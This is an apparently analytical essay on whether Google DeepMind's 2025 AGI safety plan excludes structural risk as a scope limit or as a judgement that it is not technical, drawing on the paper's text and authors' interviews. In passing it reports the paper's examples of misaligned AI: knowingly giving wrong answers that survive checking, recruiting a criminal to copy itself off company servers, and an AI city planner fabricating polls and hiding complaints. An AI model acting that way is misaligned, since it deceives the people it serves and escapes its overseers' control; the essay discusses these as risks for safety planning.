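# Scope limitation or dismissal: how to read AI developers' exclusion of structural risk

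## The 2025 paper, structural risk and the two readings of its exclusion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some publish plans for doing so without catastrophe. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released its plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al.), on 2 April 2025. The paper is 145 pages long and has thirty authors, including Rohin Shah of the company's AGI safety team, co-founder Shane Legg, and Allan Dafoe, who previously directed a research centre on AI governance at Oxford.

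The 2025 paper names four areas of risk and plans for two of them. Structural risk, one of the areas it leaves out, is harm that comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person or one system would not have prevented. An example is a war that starts because each side fears the other's new weapons. Readers can take the omission as a limit on the scope of one document or as a judgement about what kind of problem structural risk is. Their reading affects what they should expect the company to do next.

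### What the paper covers

Shah and colleagues call their plan "a roadmap rather than a solution". It covers AI that matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they favour safety methods that a company could add to its existing training and deployment at short notice. That preference already tilts the plan towards things a developer can do alone to its own models.

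The 2025 paper still matters inside Google DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, and they refer readers to the 2025 paper for the team's overall vision.

The 2025 paper's plan covers only severe harm, which it defines as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. An event that permanently destroys humanity counts, but a fatal self-driving car crash does not, since cars with human drivers crash fatally all the time. The paper leaves it to society, rather than Google DeepMind, to decide where to draw the line between these cases. An earlier paper from the same company, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), suggested a more definite threshold of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds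 of billions of dollars in damage, and also counted political disruption on the scale of a war between states.

For most risks, Shah and colleagues would release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. They single out severe harm because humanity might not recover from it, so precautions have to come before the evidence. But precautions taken without much evidence are often the wrong ones, so they allow two responses to any given risk. A developer can propose research and safeguards now, or defer the risk until more is known about the capabilities behind it.

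The word "incident" is a poor fit for some structural risks. A slow change in who makes decisions, or in what people believe, may never produce an event with a specific date. Shah and colleagues seem aware of this, and note that their examples of structural risk may or may not count as severe harm.

### The four risk areas

The areas, with an example of each from the paper, are these:

- Misuse: a user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
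- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. It might give confident answers that stand up to human checking even though it knows they are wrong.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm through a short run of outputs, without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance.
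- Structural risks: the harm comes from the way many parties interact, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it. If everyone relied on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions, a society's values might stop developing.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by the remedy they call for rather than the damage they do. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey published earlier in 2025, treats loss of human control over AI as one subject, but Shah and colleagues divide it among three categories. If a person sets an AI loose on purpose, they call it misuse, because the defences resemble those against terrorists seeking weapons. If the AI escapes control against its developer's wishes, they call it misalignment. If people hand over influence gradually, without any AI seizing it (gradual disempowerment),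 they call it structural.

The four areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In such cases, the authors would start with the defences for both. They do not claim that the four areas cover everything.

The 2025 paper sorts risks by remedy, so a risk is classed as structural partly because the remedies for the other three areas do not fit it. The label therefore includes a judgement about solutions. A footnote gives an example. Some researchers study "multi-multi alignment", the problem of making many AI systems serve many people at once, and regard it as part of alignment research. Under the paper's definitions, most failures of that kind count as structural. The choice of categories alone can therefore exclude a topic from a technical plan, even when the people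 working on it see it as technical.

Outside researchers have since used the same four categories of AI risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural harms) in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents. They say the structural risk comes from large numbers of agents replacing human operators, because agents with similar training tend to act alike, and faster than people. As of March 2026, they considered such risks mostly theoretical.

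Short summaries of the paper can mislead. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) describes structural risks as harm from the interaction of AI agents with no one system at fault. The paper's definition also includes people and organisations, so a harm could qualify even if it involved only one AI system, or if AI played only a background role. In the company's own announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Dragan, Shah and colleagues promise a "systematic and comprehensive" approach that explores all four areas, "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment", but do not mention that the paper puts structural risks out of scope.

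### Where the idea comes from

Shah and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) for the idea that harm can come from how society is organised. The article appeared in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, when policy analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents.

They objected that both categories cover only the last link in a causal chain that is often much longer: the person who misused the technology, or the system that malfunctioned. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as their builders intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped to turn a crisis into a general war.

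Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider whether the harm would have been much less likely if one party had behaved differently, as it would have been with misuse or an accident. In many other situations, the level of risk would stay about the same whatever any one party did. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

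They wanted analysts to examine two things, one of which is how AI affects the structures in which people compete. For example, better sensors and data processing might let a state track another's nuclear submarines and missiles. The other state, fearing that it could no longer retaliate after an attack, would have reason to escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no autonomous weapons were used.

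Existing structures also affect AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers might have helped, but they argue that technical investments and changes "are not sufficient by themselves".

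That claim is weaker than it may sound, because they asked for social scientists and historians to join the engineers, not replace them. They also thought that international rules on AI would need technical means of checking compliance. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a good part of the work on structural risk is technical.

The idea of structural risk changed between 2019 and 2025. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author stress in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure was first of all a perspective one could take on any risk. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, because accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. By 2025 structural risk had become one area among four, and an area, unlike a perspective, can be put out of scope.

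The Uber crash shows how much this matters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treated it as a model case of structural pressure. Read literally, the 2025 definition would exclude it, because leaving one car's emergency brake on would have prevented the death, and the brake is a clear example of "one system's safety controls". The pressures that led the engineers to switch it off remain, but the 2025 paper discusses competition between developers mainly under governance, which it also leaves out of scope.

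Dafoe is an author of both texts, which makes it hard to believe that the 2025 team left out structural risk through ignorance or contempt. The shared authorship supports little else, because Dafoe is one of the 2025 paper's thirty authors and is not marked as a core contributor, and nothing in the paper identifies who drafted the passages on structural risk.

### The two readings

On the scope reading, Shah and colleagues regard structural risks as important but outside what one technical document covers. They or someone else could still write a plan for those risks, and it might include a good deal of technical research.

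On the dismissal reading, the authors claim that structural risks are not technical problems, meaning that work on models, their training and the systems around them could not supply a main part of the solution. If so, there is no plan for a developer's safety researchers to write, now or later, and addressing these risks is the job of legislators, regulators and the public.

The authors call structural risks serious in the passage that excludes them, so there is little case for "dismissal" in the cruder sense of not taking those risks seriously. The dispute is over whether the problems are "not technical". A person can think a problem is not technical and still be very worried about it, as many people are about nuclear war. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, reads the exclusion as roughly this kind of division of labour, under the heading "That's Not My Department".

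The paper's title makes the two readings hard to separate because it describes a plan for *technical* safety. If its authors leave out a risk because they think it is not technical, they are both limiting their scope and making a claim about the risk. Both readings can therefore be partly right, and the important question is how much the exclusion depends on that claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether the authors meant to make it.

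### How to tell them apart

The reasons an author gives for leaving something out are the most direct evidence of how to read the exclusion. Reasons about the document, such as its length, methods or intended readers, support the scope reading, while reasons about the risk itself support the dismissal reading. One way to sort them is to ask whether each reason would still exclude structural risk if the same people were writing a different document, such as a safety strategy for the whole company.

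Two exclusions from the same company illustrate the two kinds of reason. Shevlane and colleagues also left structural risks out of their 2023 paper, though they called them "important". The paper was about model evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and they explained that such tests reveal less about risks that depend heavily on factors outside the model. This reason concerns the risk only as it relates to model evaluation, so it would not apply in a paper about another tool. Dafoe, Sebastian Farquhar and Lewis Ho co-wrote both the 2023 and the 2025 paper, so the 2025 team had a precedent for this kind of limit.

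The 2025 paper excludes mistakes on substantive grounds. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. This is a claim about mistakes themselves, so its truth doesn't depend on which document it appears in.

It also helps to check whether the developers say who should work on structural risk. People who think a job is worth doing but leave it to others tend to say who should do it. On the scope reading, one would hope to find a mention of another team or a planned paper, preferably with some technical content. Mentioning only governments and new institutions fits the dismissal reading at least as well. Mentioning nobody proves less, because Shevlane and colleagues named nobody to take up structural risk, and their exclusion is about as clear a scope limit as there is.

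Google DeepMind's later work is also evidence for choosing between the two readings. If the authors were only limiting the scope of one document, technical work on structural risk should eventually appear in the company's research papers, safety policies or model tests. If they thought the problem was not technical, there should be no such work, though there might be plenty on policy. Technical follow-up would count heavily against the idea that the company as a whole holds the dismissive view, but a lack of it could just as easily come from short staffing or other priorities. Google DeepMind also has many teams, so if a different group took up structural risk, that would show more about what the company is willing to fund than about what these thirty authors meant in April 2025.

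## What the paper's text says

Shah and colleagues explain why they leave out structural risk in several places between the abstract and the conclusion, and the explanations are not all the same. Their section on structural risk takes up about a page, compared with fourteen pages on countering misuse and thirty-eight on countering misalignment. In the abstract they state only that they focus on misuse and misalignment, and in the conclusion they do not mention structural risk.

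| Passage | What the authors leave out | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Extended abstract, "Risk areas" | Structural risks | The category is "much bigger", and each risk often needs a "bespoke approach". The risks are also "much harder for an AI developer to address", as they often need new norms or institutions. |
| Extended abstract, "Limitations" | Structural risks | "they require bespoke approaches" |
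| Section 1, "Governance" | Races between developers and similar issues | These need "wider societal engagement", and the paper is about Google DeepMind's approach. |
| Section 2.1 | Gradual disempowerment | The authors expect it to need a bespoke approach. |
| Section 4.4 | Structural risks | Settling what counts as a solution may take a political discussion. A single technical solution for all or most of the risks is unlikely. |
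| Footnote 4 | Most failures of multi-multi alignment | None. These are mainly structural risks "in our terminology". |

The authors never state in these passages that structural risks are not technical problems. Anyone who attributes that view to them has to infer it from the reasons they give.

Footnote 4, on multi-multi alignment, supports that inference least. The authors knew that other researchers count the topic as alignment, and they moved it under another heading without arguing that those researchers were wrong. This decision about vocabulary fits the scope reading.

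The remaining reasons for excluding structural risk are that the risks are too varied for one plan and that dealing with them takes more than a company can do alone.

### Too varied for one plan

The authors' most frequent reason for excluding structural risk is that it needs a bespoke approach, which follows from their decision to group risks by remedy. A developer can use the same refusal training, monitoring, access limits and security against a would-be bioterrorist as against a hacker, and the authors expect these measures to work for most dangerous capabilities that future models may have.

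The paper groups risks by shared treatment, but structural risks need separate treatment. The examples in section 4.4 include people who are distracted from real relationships by AI companions, AI systems that take over political and economic responsibilities, and states that can attack one another more deniably. A defence against one of these would not obviously help with the others. The section also mentions the "countless combinations" of such problems. The category looks partly like a place for risks that did not fit the other three.

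The need for bespoke approaches mostly concerns what one document can cover, so it favours the scope reading. A paper on gradual disempowerment alone would have no trouble with variety, because it would cover only one risk, and Google DeepMind could write a series of such papers. The need for bespoke approaches also leaves open what those approaches would be. They could be new laws, new training methods or both.

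The wording differs slightly between passages. Under "Risk areas", the paper says that each risk "often" needs its own approach, which leaves room for some structural risks to share one. The "Limitations" section omits "often". This is probably just a summary of the earlier passage, but a reader who sees only the summary will come away with a stronger claim than the paper first made.

The paper's diagram of the four areas also gives an impression of variety. It lists a key driver of risk under each area. For misuse, the driver is that the user is an adversary, and for misalignment, that the AI is an adversary. For structural risks, the entry is "Incentives, culture, etc.", which is more an open-ended list than a single driver.

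The company may have used a narrower label elsewhere. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the rival developer Anthropic, gives the driver of structural risks as "Conflicting incentives" in the newsletter *Import AI 407*. This wording probably comes from the diagram in the company's announcement, since Clark and the announcement by Dragan and colleagues both use "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes". Conflicting incentives would be a more specific subject than incentives, culture and so on, and economists and computer scientists already have methods for studying it. But a label in a diagram is weak evidence of why the company left a topic out, and a designer may simply have changed the wording.

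In section 4.4, the authors repeat the point about variety more strongly. They think it unlikely that there will be "a single technical solution for all or most of them". This is the closest they come, in writing about structural risk, to claiming that the problems are not technical.

The dismissal reading does not follow from the paper's text. According to the paper, no single technical solution would deal with most structural risks. That reading requires a different claim, that for all or nearly all structural risks, technical work could not supply a main part of the solution. The first claim can be true while the second is false. Doctors cure many diseases with drugs, for example, although no single drug cures most diseases. Similarly, each structural risk might have its own good technical remedy even if no one remedy worked for most of them.

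The paper doesn't usually require a single solution, either. Its misuse plan combines several imperfect defences in the hope that they will fail in different ways, and it warns that one popular method, training a model on attacks against it, is "not a silver bullet". If the lack of one fix were enough to put a risk beyond technical work, misuse would be excluded too. The defences against misuse do work for many kinds of misuse, so one paper can describe them all, but that difference is again about what fits in the paper.

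However, the passage is also some evidence of a belief that technical work has a limited role here. Someone who believed that each structural risk had its own technical answer would more naturally have written that there were too many answers to cover. The paper specifies a "technical" solution where it could have said just "solution", which suggests that a good deal of the answer is expected to come from elsewhere. The preceding sentence, about political discussion, also suggests this. But the paper hedges the claim with "unlikely" and does not argue for it.

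### More than a developer can do alone

The paper calls structural risks "much harder for an AI developer to address", which is a claim about the developer. This reason would apply equally to a safety strategy for all of Google DeepMind, so it is more than a limit on one paper. It would be weaker for a government, or for several companies acting together. Addressing structural risks might still be worth attempting even if it is much harder than stopping misuse.

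This reason rests on the claim that structural risks often require new norms or institutions. If so, a developer could align its own models perfectly and still leave the main work undone. This is the best support in the text for the dismissal reading, but it supports only a moderate version. The claim again includes the word "often", and new institutions may need technical tools, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought international rules on AI would.

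The authors also do not apply this standard to the rest of their plan. The misuse plan has a section on "societal readiness", which means using AI to strengthen society against attacks that AI makes easier. They suggest analysing genetic material in wastewater to catch pandemics early, working with power companies to patch their software, and creating "community notes for the entire internet", after the system that lets social network users add corrections to misleading posts. A developer could not do much of this alone either, but here the authors treat that as a reason to find partners.

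Some of these tools would help with harms that the authors class as structural. In section 4.4, they worry that people may not know what to trust once most information is AI-generated, and that misinformation may make democracies harder to run. Their misuse plan proposes tools against misinformation and mentions SynthID, Google's system for watermarking and identifying AI-generated content. They propose no specific remedy for the same confusion when it comes from everyone's ordinary use of AI rather than from a propagandist, although a watermark works the same way in both cases.

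Dragan and colleagues blur this line further in the announcement. Under the heading of misuse, they warn that advanced AI may influence public beliefs in ways that have "unintended societal consequences". The paper defines misuse as intentional, so this sounds more like a structural risk. The overlap makes it hard to believe that the authors thought technology could do nothing about structural risks. Quite possibly, they never compared the two lists.

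The point about political discussion in section 4.4 is about the risks themselves. For example, people may lose their sense of achievement if AI does more of their work. An engineer asked to fix this would not know what to test for, because people disagree about what a good outcome would be. On its face, this favours the dismissal reading, since people would disagree whatever kind of document this was.

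Disagreement about goals need not rule out a technical approach. Elsewhere, the authors leave it to society to decide which harms are severe, but still write a technical plan against severe harm. They could have done the same for at least some structural risks by listing the outcomes people might choose and the tools each would need. They also write only that a solution "may" require political discussion.

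In the governance paragraph of section 1, the authors discuss races between developers. They write that if one company rushes ahead without regard to safety, restraint by the others may achieve little. They put these issues out of scope because the paper is about Google DeepMind's approach. Nearly anyone who uses "structural" in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense would count such a race as a structural problem. It is plainly excluded here for reasons of scope, since a paper about one company's approach does not cover what all the companies must do together. The authors even give the paper a small part in the remedy, as a step towards agreement on standards and best practices.

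Shah and colleagues do not reuse Shevlane and colleagues' argument that structural risks depend heavily on factors outside the model. They agree that structural risks depend on such factors, but observe that misuse and mistakes do too. They think examining the model is enough only for misalignment, and then only for specific inputs. Since they have a full technical plan for misuse, dependence on the outside world cannot be what makes a risk unsuitable for such a plan.

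### Mistakes and superintelligence

The authors exclude mistakes because they think mistakes are comparatively unlikely to cause severe harm. They make no such estimate for structural risks, so the text gives no reason to think they judged those risks unlikely.

Mistakes are also out of scope, but the paper gives them more practical attention than structural risks. It lists four ways to reduce them: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before it carries them out, and deploying it in stages. The paper also describes where its optimism about mistakes might be wrong. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger, and armed forces might deploy unreliable systems because of competitive pressure.

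The military example does not fit neatly under mistakes, because competition between armed forces is a structural cause. The paper suggests that people could ban AI from such settings, which is a political remedy, and cites the agreement between the leaders of the United States and China that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. So although the paper is technical, it proposes a political remedy for a harm it classes under mistakes. For structural risks it offers no comparable list of remedies, only the remark that better alignment techniques will help people carry out solutions.

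One innocent explanation for the difference is that safety engineers have long worked on reducing mistakes, so the authors had established methods to summarise in a few lines. Structural risks have no standard set of remedies. If so, the short treatment reflects the state of the field in 2025 and is little evidence of whether the problems are technical.

The authors take a third approach to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. They defer it because nobody yet knows what capabilities it would have, and they think safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise. They consider deferral safe because they think progress in AI rarely comes in large jumps. They expect to see the relevant capabilities approaching and to have time to respond, provided that safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research.

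Structural risks do not fit this pattern either. The paper defers only risks that "do not seem plausible given currently foreseeable capability improvements". It does not suggest that structural risks depend on an unforeseen capability, and several of its examples do not. People were already using companion chatbots and reading AI-generated text when the paper came out.

The exclusion also does not match the other option the paper allows for any given risk, which is to address it now. The paper puts gradual disempowerment out of scope because it will need a bespoke approach. It neither addresses the risk nor defers it pending evidence about capabilities. New evidence about a capability could bring a deferred risk back into the plan, but it would not remove the need for a bespoke approach to gradual disempowerment.

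The paper argues that some other risks are too unlikely or too speculative to plan for, but it does not argue this about structural risks, so a reader cannot fairly take their exclusion to mean that. Its main reasons for excluding them are their variety and the limits of what a developer can do.

### How much time there is

Section 4.4 gives a second definition of structural risk. In the extended abstract, the test is whether changing one person or one system would have prevented the harm. Section 4.4 defines structural harms as those that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over such a long period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them.

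Section 4.4 uses time to separate structural risks from mistakes. A mistake comes from a sequence of outputs short enough that society stays roughly constant while the AI produces it, whereas a structural risk develops over long enough for society to change. But some harms from interaction happen quickly. If thousands of AI trading agents reacted to one another and crashed a market within minutes, the crash could be structural by the extended abstract's definition but not by section 4.4's.

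The definition includes the available time, but the paper does not list it among its reasons for excluding structural risk. It might still help explain the exclusion. The paper argues for precaution against severe harm because nobody can safely wait for such harm to happen before acting. A slow harm gives warnings, so a developer might reasonably deal first with dangers that come without warning.

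This is hard to reconcile with the authors' assumptions about the pace of AI. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate research, including AI research, starting a feedback loop of accelerating progress. Developers would then have "very little calendar time" to notice problems and respond. They cite a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose median estimate is that three years will pass between AI that can automate a fifth of human cognitive labour, weighted by economic value, and AI that can automate nearly all of it. They also cite a 2025 estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill that there is a more than 50 per cent chance that AI leads to at least a century of technological progress within a decade.

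If the world changed that fast, the slow processes in section 4.4 would presumably speed up too. If AI systems become able to do nearly all cognitive work within a few years, their takeover of the economy cannot be spread over generations.

One possible reply is that "plenty" is relative, since three years is long compared with the moment in which an AI agent burns out a power line. The paper also includes the qualifier "in principle". It treats acceleration as a possibility to plan for and reports the views of economists who doubt it. If they are right, there is no conflict. Daron Acemoglu, one of these economists, predicted that AI would add no more than 0.9 per cent to US GDP over ten years.

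A better reply would borrow the paper's answer to acceleration in general, which is to use AI to speed up safety work. AI may well be able to speed up writing code or running experiments, but it is less clear how it would speed up the development of the new norms and institutions that structural risks are supposed to need. In its discussion of misuse, the paper says that defensive institutions "typically take time to evolve and adapt", and that society will need time to build the norms, laws and incentives to handle new risks. It does not explain why institutions would respond more quickly to structural risks.

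Some of the paper's examples would also leave no time to act at the end. It mentions that AI could make dictatorships more stable and lock in a society's values. If a society moves slowly toward lock-in, people have time to act only when they recognise it beforehand, because lock-in by definition cannot be undone later.

The authors wanted safeguards that a company could apply at short notice, but they left one of their four risk areas to remedies that may take a long time to build. This is a weakness in their planning on either reading, though we can't infer much from it about whether they thought structural risks were technical.

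### Serious, but perhaps not severe

The authors call the problems in section 4.4 "serious" and say in brackets that these may or may not count as severe harm. The two statements are compatible, since a harm could ruin many lives and still fall short of the paper's threshold for severe harm.

The bracket is also odd given that the whole paper is limited to severe risks, "even though other risks are also important". If the authors thought structural risks were not severe enough, they could have excluded them on that ground alone. That would have been a simple limit on scope, with no need to mention bespoke approaches, institutions or politics. Presumably they didn't do this because it would have worked for only some of their examples.

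Those examples range widely, from AI entertainment distracting people from more genuine pursuits to AI systems taking over political and economic responsibilities until there is a "gradual loss of control for humanity". It is hard to think of a reasonable definition of significant harm to humanity that excludes humanity's loss of control over its future. The paper's source for the danger of lasting dictatorship is a 2020 work by the philosopher Toby Ord, which it also cites when it names existential risks as clear cases of severe harm.

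The paper's treatment of misalignment makes the hesitation look even stranger. In one scenario, an AI system helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout, fabricates polls that show public support, and hides complaints. The paper gives this as an example of misalignment that "could lead to severe harms". If officials across a country came to rely on AI planners, and residents lost their say without any deception, the paper would class the problem as structural and leave open whether it was severe.

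In their defense, the city planner illustrates a deceptive long-term goal, which might do much worse things elsewhere, and they may have meant the hesitation to apply to the milder structural examples. But they do not separate the milder examples from the graver ones, so a reader cannot tell which structural risks they think deserve precautions now. The bracket gives little support to either reading, because it shows doubt about how bad the harms would be, and both technical and political harms can be mild or catastrophic.

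### What the authors leave open

Several passages favour the scope reading more directly. The paper's "Limitations" section says that technical work is only half of the picture, and that a full approach would also discuss governance, which is "equally if not more important". It would be strange to read this as contempt for anything outside the technical plan.

However, the authors describe governance as vital, and structural risks are a separate item in the same paragraph. They illustrate why governance matters with an example of misuse, in which a criminal can switch to another company's model if only one developer adds safeguards. They then write that "in addition" they do not address structural risks. The passage therefore shows that they can leave out something they regard as vital, but not that they rank structural risks equally high. The heading provides a little more evidence, because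 it presents structural risks as a limitation, and people usually list as limitations the things that a fuller account would contain.

The paper also says that excluding structural risks does not mean doing nothing about them, since much of its technical work will be relevant to them too. Its example is that techniques for aligning a model to any chosen target would allow governments to "regulate models to fuzzy specifications". A legislature might require AI assistants not to make users dependent on them. Nobody can write that requirement as an exact rule in code, but a developer with good alignment techniques could train a model to follow it, so the law would have some effect.

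This is a real technical contribution, and it rules out the crudest version of the dismissal reading, on which technical work would be irrelevant. It also seems to reflect a division of labour in which society decides what it wants and alignment research lets models comply. Section 4.4 says that better techniques will "at least improve our ability to implement solutions", which suggests that the solutions will come from elsewhere. That sentence is also consistent with the moderate dismissal view, that technical work could help but not supply a main part of the answer.

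The example also concerns aligning one model at a time. By the paper's definition, changing one system's alignment would not have prevented a structural harm, so for the example to work, a regulator would have to impose the target on many systems at once. The paper does not discuss the technical questions this raises, such as how to check that many different models comply, or how models that each meet the target will behave together.

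They come close to such a question in the misuse plan, where they assume that dangerous capabilities will arise in single models from large developers. They allow that this may stop being true if capabilities begin to emerge from the interaction of many components that are each easy to copy. Safeguards on any one component would then fail, because an attacker could rebuild it without them. They present this as a gap in a technical plan and do not leave it to politicians. The ​problem resembles their definition of structural risk closely enough to show that they could see a harm from interaction as an engineering problem.

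At the end of section 4.4, the authors leave "the development of approaches" to structural risks "for future work". This is the paper's most explicit statement that the exclusion is not permanent, and it would make little sense if they thought there was no approach to develop. But academic authors use the phrase "future work" for nearly everything they omit, and it doesn't commit anyone in particular to doing the work. The approaches might be technical or might be proposals for new institutions.

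The authors are more specific about other omissions. They leave superintelligence to "future safety and security research", which is their own field. They set aside goal drift, in which an AI's aims change as it learns and reasons after training, but say that developers should keep monitoring the ability that would make it plausible. They leave out agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems work, because it is not yet mature enough. They say they would be "keen to incorporate" it if there were enough evidence that it helped. They don't name a field for structural risks, anything to monitor, or any evidence that would change their minds.

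## What the paper's authors have said in interviews

Shah and colleagues leave structural risk to "future work" without saying who should do it, but several of them have discussed the subject in interviews. The interviews are good evidence of what those individuals believe but weaker evidence about the paper, because thirty people can agree to the same sentence for different reasons and most of the relevant remarks date from before April 2025. The early dates are also an advantage, because the speakers were not defending a decision they had already published.

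### Rohin Shah in 2021

Shah, the paper's first-named author, discussed structural risk in *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Lucas Perry. He was then a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. When Perry asked whether they had missed any arguments for AI as an existential risk, Shah brought up the division of risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks.

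Shah's main example of a structural risk was an economy that stops serving human needs. In his scenario, firms use AI to produce more goods and earn more profit, until the economy is giant, nobody fully understands it, and it no longer makes what people find useful. Humans permanently lose their power, although no single AI system has done anything bad. This is close to what the 2025 paper calls gradual disempowerment. Shah also mentioned war, which might threaten human survival if AI made weapons destructive enough.

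Perry asked Shah which category worried him most. Shah said it was probably not misuse, and he went back and forth between accidents and structural risks. "Most days" he thought structural risks were more likely than accidents to end in disaster, though he qualified this with a "maybe" and admitted that he did not understand structural risks well. He counted misalignment, the problem he worked on, as an accident risk. Earlier in the interview he had put the chance of human extinction from misalignment at about 5 per cent, allowing for people's efforts to prevent it, but had called the methods behind such numbers "utterly arbitrary". He gave no figure for structural risks.

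He said he worked on alignment instead because he thought a given amount of work would reduce risk more there, at least "on the current margin", meaning for the next bit of effort anyone added. He thought alignment had one or two core problems, so one or two solutions might remove most of the danger, whereas structural risks would each need their own solution. Five stories of structural catastrophe, he said, would have little in common except that they involved humans and AI interacting. He also thought he was personally much better suited to alignment.

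Shah made the paper's argument about bespoke approaches three and a half years before the paper did. He used it to decide where to direct research effort, and did not say whether the separate solutions would be technical or political. This favours the scope reading. But the argument applies to more than one document, so a research team that accepted it would choose alignment year after year without ever deciding that structural risks were not technical problems.

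When Perry mentioned ARCHES, a research agenda by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in 2021, Shah said he thought of it as "a technical paper about structural risks". This bears directly on the dismissal reading, because it shows that he believed technical work on structural risk existed. He may have changed his mind by 2025, or thought such work useful but secondary, which the moderate form of the dismissal reading allows.

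Shah also disagreed with Critch about whether industry would solve much of alignment anyway. Critch expected it to, in particular the problem of learning what people prefer. Shah agreed that companies would train AI on human preferences, but he doubted that they would notice hidden failures without dedicated teams. If Critch were right, safety researchers, who are scarce, would have less reason to work on alignment and more reason to work on structural risks.

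### Shah in December 2025

Shah was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind when he appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Wiblin, the host, recorded the interview on 4 December 2025, and it came out in 2026. Shah said at the start that the opinions were his own, not the company's.

The podcast titled one chapter "Governance might be a bigger bottleneck than alignment", but Shah's own claim was narrower. He argued that if AI systems speed up AI research, developers could use the same systems to speed up safety research, because the two kinds of work are very similar. Governance takes different skills, and AI that is excellent at machine learning may not be much good at it. Even if it were, society might not be willing to use it for governance. Capabilities researchers want AI to accelerate their work, but Shah did not get the sense that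 people in governance do.

Wiblin objected that some governance organisations are keen to use AI in this way. Shah agreed that non-profits and think tanks close to the AI safety community would, but said they make up a small fraction of governance. Wiblin then asked which problems only national governments could address. Shah had no concrete examples, but said that somebody needs to watch the AI companies and hold them accountable, and that it would be shocking if a century's worth of progress in a decade raised no problems that needed government. He said of the whole difficulty, "I don't really know what to do about it".

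Shah was talking about governance in general, but his doubt applies to structural risks if they need new institutions as often as the 2025 paper suggests.

Shah said that if he had to change careers, the top two things he would do are accelerate governance and produce scorecards that grade AI companies on safety, as the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman does on his site AI Lab Watch. Because Shah leads technical research, these choices are strong evidence that he doesn't see governance as a minor problem for other people to handle. However, he did not present either as a response to structural risk. Much of what he wanted from governance was outside scrutiny of companies, which would also help against misuse and misalignment. His urgency about governance therefore doesn't show that he feels the same urgency about the risks that the paper leaves out.

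A later chapter covers the 2025 paper. Wiblin asked what the plan suggested the company would not prioritise. Shah could easily have mentioned structural risk, but he talked about forecasting. He said his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead and does not try to solve every problem that superintelligence might bring. His answer suggests that, eight months after publication, the exclusion of structural risk was not the first thing he thought of, but it does not show why. He may have taken it for granted that a technical plan would leave out such risks, or he may have found forecasting more interesting.

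When Wiblin spoke of things the company was "committing" to do, Shah corrected this to "planning to do". He objects to most public commitments by AI companies because the best course of action changes as research does, and because companies can get out of them anyway. Someone with this view would be unlikely to promise a follow-up paper on structural risk even if he wanted one, so the lack of a promise in the 2025 paper is weaker evidence of dismissal than it would otherwise be.

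### Allan Dafoe on what governments must do

Dafoe gave an interview to 80,000 Hours around late 2024, some months before the paper appeared. He directs Google DeepMind's frontier safety and governance team, whose work includes advising on norms, policies, regulations and institutions. At least one team at the company was therefore already responsible for relevant work, although Dafoe described it as "quite small".

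He told Wiblin that structural risks are "not an exclusive category", because social structures make accidents and misuse more or less likely. His example was the Cuban missile crisis. The American and Soviet leaders were acting legitimately on behalf of their countries, and their weapons had no design flaws, but their geopolitical situation led them to take terrible risks. He and Zwetsloot had put forward this view in 2019, and he still held it shortly before co-authoring a paper that treats structural risk as one of four areas. That is a good reason not to assume that every author would explain the paper's categories in the same way.

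Dafoe also made the clearest statement by any of the authors in favour of the dismissal reading: "structural risks require a societal-level solution, typically from government". He added that if a risk crosses borders, the solution has to be international. This is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Wiblin had asked him to explain why such risks are hard to handle at the company level rather than the government level. The question already contained most of the answer, and Dafoe began his reply with "as you say".

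He argued mainly that structural effects are hard to predict by testing the technology, because they are indirect and emerge from many interactions. No test of a railway would have shown that it would favour whichever army mobilised first. A developer might therefore miss a structural risk, but might still be able to do something about it once someone had found it. An engineer who learned that rigid timetables made mobilisation irreversible could try to design more flexible ones.

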